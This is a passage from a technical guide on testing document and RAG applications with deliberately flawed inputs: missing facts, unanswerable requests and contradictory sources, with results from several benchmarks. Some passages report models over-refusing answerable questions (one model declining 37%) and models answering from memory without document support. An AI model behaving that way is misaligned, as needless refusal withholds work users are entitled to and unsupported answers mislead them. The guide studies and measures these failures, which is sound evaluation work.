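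$$\Pr(\text{error} > \epsilon) \le 2\exp\left(-2n(\epsilon - \Delta_T)_+^2\right).$$

The plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. If the tester instead draws $m_t$ new items in each round, the limit is $\sum_t 2\exp(-2m_t\epsilon^2)$, which has no drift term.

For a fixed set of 1,600 items and an acceptable error of five percentage points, the probability of a larger error is at most 0.0007 if there is no drift. This limit rises to 0.56 with a drift of three points and to 2 with a drift of five. Since no probability exceeds 1, the theorem guarantees nothing about the fixed set at five points of drift, though this doesn't prove that the set fails.

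The paper's appendix answers this objection with a lower limit on the probability of failure, $1 - 2\exp(-2n(\Delta_T - \epsilon)_+^2)$. If the drift is ten points, the set of 1,600 items will be wrong by more than five points with at least 99.9% probability. The result is correct, but it assumes the drift, and if the true average has moved ten points away from what the test measures, the test will obviously miss it by more than five. The theorem doesn't show how far real test sets have drifted, which has to be measured.

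The theorem also describes memorisation poorly. Its proof assumes that the fixed items are a random sample that has had no influence on the model. Training a model on those items violates this assumption and can make its score on them much too high, even if the drift is zero. The reason to use new items is therefore the worry that answers have leaked, which is reasonable without the theorem.

Even with new items, a model trained on output from the same 176 instructions could learn to recognise the edits, a risk that Muhamed and colleagues acknowledge. New items also make rounds harder to compare, since a lower score may only mean that the items are more difficult. A sensible compromise is to keep a private fixed set for comparing versions and add a small batch of new items in each round. If the score on the fixed set keeps rising and the score on new batches doesn't, the team has probably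 overfitted.

### Unanswerable requests for an application's own documents

*RefusalBench* gives the passages directly to the model, so it doesn't test retrieval. A ready-made list of unanswerable questions is also a weak test of a RAG application, because when the questions are unrelated to its documents, the search finds nothing relevant and declining is easy. *RAGProbe* (2024) presents a tool that generates questions from an application's own documents, along with questions that those documents don't answer. UAEval4RAG, which Peng, Choubey and colleagues present in *Unanswerability Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2024), covers a wider range of cases, generating six kinds of unanswerable request for any document store.

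Three kinds match the defects in this field:

- Underspecified requests, such as "Is a pet allowed?" when the user hasn't named a place.
- Requests with a false assumption, such as one for the opening date of a Disney resort in Georgia, which doesn't exist.
- Out-of-database requests, which fit the topic of the store but have no answer in it.

The other three are unsafe requests, nonsense, and requests for a format the application can't handle, such as a photo from a text-only system.

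For every category except out-of-database requests, the tool picks a random passage and asks a model to write a request and explain why it fits the category. The same model then checks the request and explanation, and the tool keeps only the requests that pass. Three authors reviewed 100 generated requests for each of two datasets and judged 92% correct.

An out-of-database request needs a fact that the store lacks. The tool extracts key phrases from the store and looks for recent news articles about them. A model turns each article into a question with an answer. The tool then searches the store for that question, and a model checks that none of the retrieved passages answers it. Using recent news also makes the tested model less likely to know the answer from training. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* (2026) reports an experiment in which three models each got five irrelevant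 documents. When the models failed to notice that the documents lacked the answer, they answered from prior knowledge, sometimes correctly, but without support from the documents.

The weak point is the search, which can miss a passage containing the answer and lead the tool to label an answerable question as unanswerable. If the application then misses the same passage and declines to answer, it gets credit for a retrieval failure. *Automating Multi-Hop RAG Evaluation via TRIAD* warns of bias when question generation and testing share a search index and use similar retrieval models. The check for absence should therefore use a different search method from the application's, and important items need a fuller audit.

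For an underspecified request, Peng and colleagues count a response as acceptable if the application refuses, asks for clarification or covers several readings. Even so, these requests were among the hardest. On a store built for trivia questions, GPT-4o responded acceptably to 81% of out-of-database requests but only 17% of underspecified ones, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 95% and 30%. Both models date from 2024, but the gap is a reason not to test only requests for absent facts, which are the easiest to generate in bulk.

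The same experiments show that a system can become more cautious without losing accuracy. In one configuration on the trivia store, a prompt with added instructions about rejecting requests raised acceptable responses to unanswerable requests from 53.2% to 84.3%, while correct answers to ordinary questions barely changed, from 88.0% to 88.4%. Another prompt made the system too cautious, cutting correct answers to 74.8% without further increasing acceptable responses to unanswerable requests. On harder questions that combine several facts, even the first prompt reduced correct answers from 49.0% to 44.0%.

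Peng and colleagues compare such settings by adding 0.7 times the share of correct answers to 0.3 times the share of acceptable responses. On the trivia store, the default prompt scores 77.6, the better one 87.2 and the overcautious one 77.3. A team whose application pays invoices might reverse these weights.

### A recipe for a small team

A small team can take 20 clean items and make two flawed copies of each, one with a mild edit and one with a serious edit. With the originals, that gives 60 inputs, which one person can read. The team doesn't need 176 instructions or four verifiers for this. Sixty inputs are enough to find common failures but too few to measure failure rates precisely.

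1. Collect real documents and write questions about them. Keep those that the application answers correctly several times in a row, and confirm by hand that the document supports the answer.
2. Ask each question without the document. If the model still gets it right, replace the question, since it can answer from memory.
3. List the defects that matter for the application. For each, write a mild edit that still allows an answer and a serious one that doesn't. Include a few items with two defects.
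4. Write down the expected response to each edited item before running anything. If several responses are acceptable, list them all.
5. Make the edits. A script can delete a line or change a figure, while changes of wording may need a model. If the application reads files, edit the file and then inspect the text that reaches the model.
6. Give each edited item to two strict models that are not under test. Ask them what the right response is without showing them the expected one, and discard or repair the item if they disagree with it.
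7. Have a person do the same, for every item if the set is small and for a random sample of each defect if it is large. Publish the share of faulty items alongside the results.
8. For a RAG application, add requests that its own store can't answer, and check for absence with a different search method.
9. Run the clean, mild and serious versions together. For each defect, count over-refusals separately from *missed flags*, which are answers to degraded items that neither resolve the defect nor mention it.
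10. Keep some items away from whoever adjusts the prompt, and replace part of the set in each round.

Each item also needs a record, so that somebody else can repeat the edit or dispute the label. For an invoice with lines of 400, 250 and 350, it might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Clean source | The original invoice file, with the question "What is the total?" and the answer 1,000 |
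| Edit | Printed total changed from 1,000 to 1,100 |
| Severity | Serious, because nothing on the page settles which figure is right |
| Expected response | Reports the printed total of 1,100 and notes that the lines add up to 1,000 |
| Evidence location | Page 1, the three line amounts and the total |

The mild version of this item has the same changed total and an extra line reading "tax, 10%: 100". Its expected response is 1,100, with no warning.

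## How do you test with missing information?

A tester might delete the clause of a lease that requires the tenant to give two months' notice, then ask the application how much notice the tenant must give, expecting it to reply that the lease sets no period. But the summary on page 1 may repeat the period, or another clause may imply it by requiring a tenant leaving on 31 August to write by 30 June. Even if the tester removes both, a model may answer "two months" because its training data contained many leases with that term. The tester could therefore mark an answer that the lease supports as a failure, or a lucky guess as a success.

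Testers can delete a fact from the document, show the model only part of the document, ask for something the document never contained, or use a record that is explicitly incomplete, such as a lease whose notice clause reads "to be agreed". All four methods can still leave the answer available to the model, so each needs its own check.

### Does the text contain enough?

Every such item needs a label for whether the supplied text is enough to answer the question. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) define a question $Q$ with context $C$ as having *sufficient context* if and only if there is an answer $A'$ that is plausible for $Q$ given the information in $C$. "Plausible" means that $A'$ could be an answer to the question, such as a place if the question is about a birthplace.

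A text can be sufficient even if the answer it gives is false. Testers can label a lease with a misprinted notice period sufficient without knowing the real period. But the text must contain every fact needed to reach the answer. If it gives only the birthplace of Bob's mother, it is insufficient for a question about where Bob was born. It becomes sufficient if it also names Alice as his mother and gives New York as the birthplace of all her children. Joren and colleagues also count inconclusive and contradictory contexts as insufficient, so the label alone doesn't identify the defect.

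A model can label whether a context contains enough information to answer a question. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given instructions and one worked example, matched human labels on 93.0% of 115 deliberately difficult items. A search for the reference answer in the context matched them on 80.9% and missed about a quarter of the sufficient contexts. A tester who deletes a fact and then only searches for the deleted words will therefore mark some items as unanswerable when a reader can still answer them.

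Leading models from 2024 still answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the context was insufficient. Joren and colleagues think memory explains most of this, but some correct answers remained after they removed the questions that a model could answer without documents. A model has an even chance of guessing the answer to a yes/no question, and partial context can supply the one fact missing from its memory. Test questions should therefore have many possible answers, and a correct guess should still count as unsupported.

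Joren and colleagues combine the label with the model's own confidence to decide when an application should abstain. If it declined whenever the label was "insufficient", it would lose the correct answers that the model gives despite missing information. Their approach makes sense for a trivia tool, but when the question is about a private lease, a correct answer from memory is a coincidence, and the user can't tell it from a wrong one.

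### Deleting the fact

Important facts are hard to delete completely because people often repeat them. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) removed facts from notes of medical consultations to test whether LLM judges would notice. Of the 1,791 facts they found in the clean notes, 574 (32%) appeared in more than one place. Among the clinically critical details that note-writing software could plausibly get wrong, 51.6% did.

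Of 126 attempts to remove every trace of a fact, a panel of models from different developers accepted only 71. Most of the rest failed because the fact survived in some form or because the note no longer read naturally. Discarding the failures keeps the labels correct but biases the test towards facts that appear only once, which are less often critical.

Fox and colleagues therefore also kept some partial deletions. In one note, the examination section no longer records a finding, but the doctor's conclusion still cites it. If the user asks about that finding, the answer is still in the note, so the item belongs among the mild ones.

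To check that a fact has been fully deleted from a document, the tester first lists every place that states it and every figure from which a reader could derive it. After the edit, someone who hasn't seen the original tries to answer the question and cites the words or calculation that support any answer. The tester then asks the model the same question without the document to see whether it can answer from its training data.

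An unusual value in the clean version makes leaks easier to recognise. If the original lease requires eleven weeks' notice and the model still answers "eleven weeks" after the notice period is deleted, the edited document almost certainly still contains a trace of it. If the model answers "two months", it is probably relying on what leases usually contain.

### Cutting the window

Applications often show the model a *window*, an extract from a longer document. Choosing a window that leaves out clause 9 creates a missing-information item without any editing. This can also happen by accident, when someone writes a question after reading the whole document but the test supplies only an extract. Joren and colleagues' automatic rater labelled 55.4% of the contexts they took from MuSiQue as insufficient, although they used only questions that the dataset treats as answerable.

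In *What the Window Does Not Contain*, Alam (2026) audited Probity, a new benchmark, for this fault. Probity has 470 items, each pairing a venture-financing document with a question about one of its provisions. For each item, a person read the full document, recorded the answer and saved a supporting quotation. Alam then searched for the quotation in both the source document and the window.

The audit flagged 36 items. In 31 of them, the only fault was a quotation outside the window. Two others had a quotation missing from the source text, and three failed both checks. There may be more faulty items, because the audit couldn't check 49 items against their sources.

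The evidence can be present even when the quotation is missing. Alam classified 17 of the flagged items as having no evidence in the window. For another 17, the window held every number the answer needed, but the saved "quotation" was an ownership percentage the annotator had calculated. A text search couldn't find that percentage, but a model could still work it out by dividing one number by the other. Two more items had sufficient windows but labels that Alam couldn't trace to any document.

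Twelve model configurations answered every item 20 times. Alam counted a configuration-item pair as unstable if its 20 answers were not all the same. On the flagged items, 25.5% of pairs were unstable, compared with 8.7% on the clean items.

Alam tested whether missing evidence makes answers unstable, using a prediction fixed in advance. For the ten items where it was possible, Alam cut a new excerpt of the same length around the supporting quotation. If missing evidence was the cause, the share of unstable pairs should have fallen below 16.1%. It fell only from 26.7% to 20.8% (from 32 to 25 of 120 pairs), and the confidence interval for the change included zero. Alam withdrew the causal claim and reports only a correlation.

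Several other differences could produce the correlation. The flagged items were harder, with 72.2% accuracy against 90.9% on the rest. Most of them (83.3%) asked for a number, compared with 32% of the whole corpus. The gap remains among numerical questions, at 28.3% against 9.3%, so answer type doesn't explain all of it. But the audit flagged 25 of the 33 items about share ownership, leaving too few unflagged ones to compare within that subject. The failed repair covered only ten items, which is too few to prove that windows never matter.

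Alam also reports more instability where evidence was absent (33.8%) than where the answer needed a calculation (18.6%), and treats the two groups as separable. But according to an appendix, four of the items in the absent group were in fact calculations, and the published rate still includes them. Moving them to the calculation group lowers the absent group's rate to 23.7% and raises the calculation group's to about 28%, which reverses the order, so the published rates don't show that absent evidence is more destabilising. Labelling these items correctly matters because a model should abstain when evidence is absent but do the arithmetic when the answer can be calculated.

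Repeated runs can point a tester to suspicious items, but a stable answer may still be unsupported. A model that invents the same figure 20 times counts as stable, just like one that abstains 20 times, so someone still has to check what the answers claim.

A tester can also use the same audit to confirm that evidence is missing. The audit should show that the supporting passage is in the full document but outside the window, and that the answer can't be calculated from the text inside the window. The audit program needs testing too. Alam's first version never opened the source documents for 150 items, and it wrongly flagged eight others because their quotations contained joins that don't appear in any document. Alam recommends running such a checker on items known to be good before acting on the failures it reports.

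### Asking for something the document never held

A tester can also leave the lease unedited and ask for the landlord's phone number when the lease gives only the letting agent's. This avoids leaving traces of an edit, and the model could easily give the agent's number by mistake. The tester has to confirm that the landlord's number is nowhere in the lease, including its schedules and letterhead. If the landlord is a large company, the model may know the number from training, so a fictional or private landlord makes a better test.

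Such requests arise in real applications when a template has a section that doesn't apply. Fox and colleagues describe an audit of three commercial programs that write notes from medical consultations. Two of the programs recorded a physical examination in their notes of telephone consultations, where a physical examination is impossible.

*LIT-RAGBench* (Itai, Hasegawa and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle missing information, along with four other skills that a RAG application needs: combining documents, reasoning, matching different wordings and reading tables. The researchers wrote 54 answerable questions about fictional companies, products and people, so that models couldn't answer from memory. Each question comes with relevant passages and others that share its keywords but don't support an answer. They then removed the relevant passages and kept the rest to make 54 items where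 the model should abstain. Six more items, three with contradictions and three with passages cut off partway, bring the total to 114.

The 54 answerable questions are the clean counterparts of the abstention items. The table gives percentages for four of the 15 models on the English version. All four date from 2025. Every model's prompt included an instruction to say so when the evidence was lacking.

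| Model | Correct on the four other skills | Correct on abstention items | Declined answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.0 | 96.7 | 37.0 |
| GPT-5 | 82.8 | 93.3 | 9.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 87.0 | 88.3 | 5.6 |
| o3 | 85.2 | 83.3 | 7.4 |

Claude Sonnet 4 would look like the best model in a test made only of abstention items. But it also declined 20 of the 54 answerable questions, which is a large part of why it scored low on the other skills. GPT-5 scored about three points lower on correct abstention but declined only five of the answerable questions.

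Itai and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small, and results can change with the language. Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer 20 of the translated questions but only eight of the same questions in the original Japanese. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little. The results for contradictions and cut-off passages are anecdotal, since there were only three items of each.

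### Records that state their own gap

Some records include a note that information is missing. A lease may give the notice period as "to be agreed", a medical form may have "not recorded" beside allergies, and a scanned file may include a slip reading "page 3 missing". The application should pass this information on to the user. "The lease leaves the notice period to be agreed" is more useful than "I couldn't find a notice period" because the tenant then knows to look for a later agreement.

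In these items, unsupported answers often come from misreading the entry that marks a fact as missing. If a form lists allergies as "not recorded", an answer that the patient has none is unsupported and possibly dangerous. "None known" on the same form is a finding, while "N/A" could mean either "not applicable" or "not available". The entry may also be out of date, for example if a letter attached to a lease later settled the notice period. So the tester needs to search the rest of the file for the fact, check whether the model can answer from memory, as before, and have two people write down what the entry means. If they disagree, the item tests ambiguity rather than missing information.

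In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) provide the closest experimental evidence on whether a visible gap helps. They gave models an original text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked for the missing lines. The texts were poems, sequences of numbers and code changes from GitHub. The score, F1, rises when a model lists missing lines and falls when it lists lines that weren't missing.

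A short program that compares the two texts could solve this task, but the best of the 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, averaged only 71.2 out of 100. None of the models scored above 40 on code changes. Finding additions was much easier. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines that didn't belong into poems, three models scored nearly 99.5, but the same models scored 73.5, 32.8 and 30.2 when lines were missing.

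Marking each gap with the words "missing line" raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score from 66.9 to 83.3 and Llama 4 Maverick's from 40.2 to 62.1. Fu and colleagues suggest that the markers help because models use attention to draw on earlier parts of a text, and they can't attend to a line that isn't there. The improvement fits that explanation but doesn't establish it, because the markers also show where lines are missing and how many, which would help any reader. In this test, the models had the original to compare with the copy, which an application never has.

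A paired test for a document application uses two copies of a lease that are both missing clause 9, which sets the notice period. One copy omits the clause silently, and the other includes the line "clause 9 not included in this copy". If the application reports the gap in the second copy but invents a notice period for the first, it can abstain but doesn't detect unmarked omissions. If it invents a period for both, making gaps more visible won't be enough.

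These scores come from models more than a year old, and the website for *AbsenceBench: Language Models Can't Tell What's Missing* shows the same 2025 models at the top. In August 2026, Fox and colleagues tested a harder and more realistic version of the problem. Their judge models had to look for errors in a note based on a consultation, using the transcript but no complete note for comparison.

Fox and colleagues measured how often a judge scored a flawed note below its clean counterpart, where 50% is chance. Eight judge designs did so 79–94% of the time when the note contained added or altered facts, but only 50–63% of the time when a fact was missing. Telling the judge to also check for completeness helped only slightly. Having it list the facts in the transcript and then look for each one in the note worked better. One prompt that used this method caught 36.9% of the notes with omissions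 and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the clean ones. Without a reasoning allowance, the same prompt performed close to chance.

Noticing that something is missing from a document is much harder than checking whether a particular fact is there. An application that answers a specific question has the easier task, because the user has named the fact to look for. A request to summarise a lease doesn't name one, so a test set should include some summary requests as well. If the notice clause (clause 9) has been deleted, a good summary would mention that the lease sets no notice period.

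### When an unsupported fact fills the gap

In practice, wrong or irrelevant information often takes the place of missing information, and deletion alone doesn't reproduce this. A tenant may misremember the notice period, or the search may return a page from somebody else's lease. Madiraju tested how models react to such substitutes, using school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K dataset.

One problem mentions a man called Jones and 14 items but gives no prices. Given a question that supposed Jones was born in Ohio and asked for the total in dollars, the model replied that it couldn't determine the total because the problem contained no financial information. Given a question that supposed Jones sells each item for $3, the same model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42 without mentioning that the problem gave no price.

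The problem supports neither premise, but only the price can be used in a calculation. Madiraju also varied whether the premise was about a person in the problem or someone new, giving four combinations of 150 items each. Madiraju gave every model every version, so the comparison is between responses to the same problem.

All four models were fairly small: Gemma 4 E2B, Qwen2.5 with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and a compressed version of Gemma 4 with 26 billion. When the premise included a usable number, they flagged the question as unanswerable 8 to 30 percentage points less often and committed to an answer 9 to 37 points more often. The drop in flagging was smaller in the larger model of each family. When the premise involved a person from the problem, adding a usable number reduced flagging from 85.3% to 55.3% in the smaller Gemma and from 90.7% to 78.7% in the larger one.

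Madiraju points out that the usable premise gives the model a number and also makes the question answerable for anyone who accepts that number. $42 can therefore be read as a conditional answer, like the 1,050 for the invoice with an assumed delivery charge. So the experiment shows when these models check by default, but not whether they could check if asked.

Madiraju scored the responses by searching for set phrases and checked only 40 by hand. That check exposed a faulty rule, and correcting it made the effect larger, but other errors may remain. In a related test with SQuAD passages, the smallest Gemma flagged a missing fact 94.7% of the time when the question asked for it and 52.7% when the question asserted it. The two Qwen models flagged nearly everything either way, so not all small models show the effect.

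The pattern changed when the models graded worked solutions instead of answering. Madiraju deleted a required step from some solutions, added an invented supporting fact to others, and asked the models whether the answer followed. The largest model rejected 29.3% of the solutions with an invented fact but only 4.7% of those with a deleted step. The smaller models showed no such difference. All four models accepted at least 78% of the solutions with a deleted step, though some of those judgments are defensible because a reader could infer the step. Together with Fox and colleagues' results, this is a good reason to tell a judge model exactly which fact the tester removed.

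Tests that only delete information would show how these models respond to a gap, but not how readily they use a substitute from another source. The lease therefore needs a third version, besides the clean one and the one without clause 9, in which the clause is missing but the prompt includes a notice period from another source. If the user writes "I have to give three months' notice, so when must I write to leave on 31 August?", the application should calculate the date and add that the lease itself sets no period. If the search returns a page from the neighbour's lease, the application should not use the neighbour's notice period, even though it is the only one in the prompt.

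## How do you test with contradictory documents?

Suppose an employee asks an application how many days of annual leave she gets. Section 4 of the staff handbook gives 25 days, and the summary at the back gives 28. If the application replies "28 days", she can't tell from the reply that the handbook also gives 25. A tester can check how an application handles such conflicts by planting some in sound documents and deciding in advance the right response to each.

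A conflict can occur within one document, between documents, or between a document and what the model learned in training. When a document conflicts with the model's training, only one side of the conflict is in the text, so the test needs a different design.

### Planting the conflict

To plant a conflict within one document, a tester can take a fact that the document states twice and change one of the statements. If the fact appears only once, such as the leave allowance in a handbook, the tester can add a conflicting statement elsewhere. The conflict can also be between two table cells. In a RAG application, the search may fetch only one of the two passages, in which case the conflict isn't in the model's input and missing it isn't a model error.

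To create a conflict between two documents, the tester can copy the handbook and change the figure in the copy, or write a notice from the personnel department that gives a different figure. Conflicts that involve a third document are harder to get right. For example, one notice might give warehouse staff 25 days and another give night staff 28, which conflict only if a rota shows that some night staff work in the warehouse. *Contradiction Detection in RAG Systems* (2025) describes planting contradictions in documents from HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that require combining several facts, and asking two experts to find them. The experts found 84 of 100 contradictions that lay within one document or between two, but only 17 of 40 that depended on a third. Either the experts missed the other 23 or the edits had failed to create them. A person should therefore check that such contradictions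 exist before anyone marks a model as wrong for not reporting them.

Some statements only look contradictory. "25 days plus 8 bank holidays" and "33 days including bank holidays" describe the same allowance. *DRAGged into CONFLICTS* (Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the real example of a search for when Toyota "first" came. The search results mention 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles show that the dates refer to different events in the company's history. Cases like these make good controls, because an application that reports a conflict in them has raised a false alarm.

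To create a conflict between a document and the model's training, a tester needs a public fact that the model learned in training. The standard rate of value added tax (VAT) in the UK has been 20% since January 2011, so the tester could change the handbook's chapter on expenses to give the previous rate, 17.5%. The firm's own leave allowance wouldn't work, since it presumably wasn't in the training data. The tester should first ask for the VAT rate several times without the document, to confirm that the model answers 20%.

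### Resolvable or unresolvable

Each item also needs a label for its conflict, either *resolvable* if the documents give a good reason to prefer one value or *unresolvable* if they don't. The table shows four versions of the leave example, in which an employee asks in August how much leave she gets.

| What settles it | What the tester plants | Label | Expected response |
|---|---|---|---|
| A date | The handbook says 25. A notice from June says that the allowance rises to 28 on 1 July. | Resolvable | 28 days since 1 July, according to the June notice |
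| Authority | A team guide says 25. The handbook says 28 and states that it overrides team guides. | Resolvable | 28 days, because the handbook overrides the team guide |
| A correction notice | Section 4 says 25. A slip at the front says that this is a misprint for 28. | Resolvable | 28 days, as corrected |
| Nothing | Two undated copies of the handbook say 25 and 28. | Unresolvable | Both figures, and where each appears |

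A date settles a conflict only if it shows which rule applied at the time in question. If the employee asks about leave she took in May, the answer is still 25 days, even though the June notice is newer. The documents or the application's instructions should also establish which source takes priority, because if the tester assumes that a handbook outranks an email, the label records the tester's opinion.

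An application may answer one of these items correctly by picking the larger number, without using the date, the authority or the correction. To check, the tester can make a second version in which the same kind of evidence supports 25 and a third with no such evidence. Presenting each version in both document orders gives six inputs from one conflict.

For real documents, people have to work out the label. Cattan and colleagues collected 458 search queries, with an average of 9.2 web pages each, and had annotators record why the pages disagreed. Two annotators with linguistic training worked separately and then settled their differences, and a third reviewed the result. They sorted the queries into five categories:

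- No conflict (161 queries): the model should answer directly, without introducing doubt.
- Complementary information (115): the answers differ but can all be true, so the model should combine them.
- Conflicting opinions or research results (115): the model should summarise the views neutrally.
- Outdated information (62): the model should prefer the current answer and may mention the older one.
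- Misinformation (5): the model should disregard the inaccurate page.

Conflicts caused by outdated information or misinformation can be resolved, but conflicts of opinion usually can't. In one misinformation case, a page says that the fifth season of *Prison Break* came out on 30 May 2017. Another page says that the season premiered on 4 April and ended on 30 May, which probably explains the mistake. The set has only five misinformation cases, so anyone testing how a model treats false pages has to add most of those pages themselves.

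Models often misjudge why sources disagree. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reran the test on 406 of these queries. Gemini 3.8 Flash, a current Google model, chose the right category for 70.0% of them, compared with 61.3% for the older Gemini 2.5 Flash. At its default setting, which allows more reasoning, the newer model scored 66.7%. In Cattan and colleagues' experiments, telling a model the right category increased the share of appropriate responses by about 24 percentage points.

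Khatri and colleagues also tested 11 "decision models", which return probabilities for a fixed list of options instead of writing text. Publication dates had no measurable effect on how these models classified conflicts. The pages' wording may have made the dates redundant, and the result doesn't show that a chatbot would ignore them. A team that expects its application to prefer newer documents should still swap the dates on two documents and check whether the answer changes.

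### Recognising a conflict when told to look

*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) is a large test built from documents with planted defects. Its 4,900 problems include about 2,400 with the answer removed, 1,500 with inconsistent documents and 1,000 with documents that contradict common knowledge. Each inconsistent problem starts with a passage from one of ten question-answering datasets. GPT-4o invented a different answer and rewrote the passage to support it, and the test presents both versions together. In one example, one document correctly names the tiger in the novel *Life of Pi* as Richard Parker and another calls it William Shakespeare.

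A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, checked that each new passage supported the intended answer and no other. Three paid online workers then judged each inconsistent item, and Ming and colleagues kept those that a majority approved. People also voted on the items with the answer removed, with over 98% agreement. For documents that contradict common knowledge, a program checked only that the words of the intended answer appeared in the text. That doesn't establish that the text supports the answer, though people who answered a sample of these items got 95% right.

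None of these checks accounts for whether a reader could resolve the conflict. *FaithEval* treats every inconsistent item as unresolvable and accepts only a report of the conflict as correct. But *FaithEval* instructed GPT-4o to invent answers that challenge common sense or well-known facts, so anyone who has read *Life of Pi* knows which document is wrong. An application that answered "Richard Parker" and mentioned the odd name in the other document would arguably serve the user better than one that answered "conflict".

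The 18 models all date from September 2024 or earlier and were prompted to answer "conflict" if the documents disagreed. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so for 94.4% of the inconsistent items, GPT-4o for 93.2%, GPT-4o-mini for 57.0%, and Phi-3-medium, a Microsoft model with 14 billion parameters, for 4.0%. The passages weren't especially hard, since Cohere's Command R answered 81% of questions correctly from the original passages and 88% from the rewritten ones. But when given both, it reported only 44.3% of the conflicts.

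The two leading models did worse when the answer had been removed, correctly answering "unknown" for only 62.1% and 59.7% of those items. Models in *AbsenceBench* were likewise worse at spotting missing lines than added ones.

The best models achieved their high scores on inconsistent items when the prompt warned them. The warning also reduced accuracy on clean passages, from 90% to 85% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 85% to 83% for GPT-4o. A test of a real application should use the application's own prompt. It should also require the answer to contain more than the word "conflict", since the employee needs to know that the two figures are 25 and 28 and where to find them.

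### Grouping the answers and giving the reasons

Reporting a disagreement between ten web pages takes more work, because the model has to sort out which pages agree, what each group claims and why. *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References* (Yuan, Kong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with ConfRAG, a set of 1,814 questions with an average of 9.58 web pages each. One question is whether to avoid dairy products when you have a cold. One page says yes because a milk protein can increase mucus, and two others say no because milk soothes a sore throat and provides nutrition.

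GPT-4o extracted an answer and reasons from each page and grouped the pages by answer. Two people then checked every question, and a third helped them settle disagreements. They found explicit contradictions in 57.2% of the questions. The annotators agreed 89.2% of the time (kappa 0.642), so even people with a written manual sometimes disagree about whether web pages conflict. Yuan and colleagues also removed pages that seemed to support several conflicting answers, which makes the groups cleaner but excludes documents that contradict themselves.

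In the experiments, each model received five of the pages and had to sort them into groups, with an answer and reasons for each group. ConfRAG scores the output in three ways, each from 0 to 1:

- Answer clustering measures how closely the model's groups of pages match the annotators' groups.
- Answer coverage is based on how many of the annotators' answers appear in the output.
- Reason coverage is based on how many of the annotators' reasons appear under the right answer.

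The table gives three of the eight sets of results. Valid groupings are those that place every page in exactly one group.

| | Answer clustering | Answer coverage | Reason coverage | Valid groupings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.466 | 0.448 | 0.157 | 76.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.459 | 0.362 | 0.114 | 84.9% |
| People (150 questions) | 0.691 | 0.510 | 0.275 | 100% |

Yuan and colleagues' scoring rule casts doubt on their conclusion that the gap mainly reflects difficulty in reasoning about conflicting evidence rather than formatting errors. An invalid grouping, such as one that lists a page twice, scores zero for clustering, and almost a quarter of GPT-4.1's outputs had one. If those zeros are included in its average, its valid groupings average about 0.61, much closer to the human score. The valid groupings may come from easier questions, so the true gap could be larger. But listing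 a page twice wouldn't count against an application that writes ordinary prose.

Even people get low coverage scores because the scoring program checks for set keywords and misses synonyms. Human scores are therefore a better reference point than 1, and GPT-4.1 comes fairly close to them on answer coverage. Its coverage fell from 0.48 with two groups to 0.32 with four, so a test set should include conflicts with more than two sides.

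ConfRAG also gives the model the number of groups to find. Yuan and colleagues do this because a model could otherwise put all the pages in one group or each page in its own. The number also reveals whether the pages disagree, which an application has to find out for itself. The scores therefore measure how well a model organises a known disagreement, but not how often it would notice one.

### Reversing the order of the documents

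If two documents disagree and neither is more credible, their order shouldn't affect the answer. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tests this with 920 yes/no health questions, each paired with one web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. Six openly available models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, answered the questions under five conditions.

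| Pages supplied | Average accuracy | Average calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 |
| Correct page only | 91.6% | 0.057 |
| Incorrect page only | 42.5% | 0.456 |
| Correct page, then incorrect page | 82.5% | 0.084 |
| Incorrect page, then correct page | 71.4% | 0.168 |

All six models were more accurate when the correct page came first. Reversing the pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of a model's answers. Accuracy fell by 19.3 percentage points for Phi-4 and by 2.1 for Qwen3.5-9B, though the smaller drop could be due to chance. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Adversarial and Conflicting Evidence*, a University of Waterloo thesis, reports that document order also affected results in tests on scientific claims and news rumours. Since the effect varies so much between models, testers should run every conflict in both orders. They should also count how many answers change,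 because an average over the two orders would hide the changes.

Han and colleagues also examined whether a model's confidence reveals the conflict. They defined confidence as the probability that the model gives to its chosen answer, with "yes" and "no" as the only options. To calculate the *calibration error*, they sorted the answers into ten bins by confidence and compared each bin's average confidence with its accuracy:

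$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{10} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\left|\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m\right|.$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$ and $n$ is the total number of answers. When the models had only the incorrect page, the error was 0.456, meaning that their confidence differed from their accuracy by an average of about 46 percentage points.

When Han and colleagues added the incorrect page to the correct one, the models' average confidence fell by only 0.05 to 0.06, depending on the order of the pages. Asked whether exercise can lower cholesterol, Qwen3-8B answered "yes" with a probability that rounds to 1 when the correct page came first, and "no" with equal certainty when the incorrect page came first. An application that asks for human review only when the model's confidence is low would have let both answers through.

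This example also shows why labels need checking. The correct page says that workouts raise HDL cholesterol and lower triglycerides, which are a different kind of fat. The incorrect page says that exercise "doesn't directly lower cholesterol". Both statements can be true, so these excerpts look more complementary than contradictory.

As a remedy, Han and colleagues combined the model's confidence $c$ with an estimate $r$ of the risk that the answer is confidently wrong:

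$$s = (1-\alpha)\,c - \alpha\,r.$$

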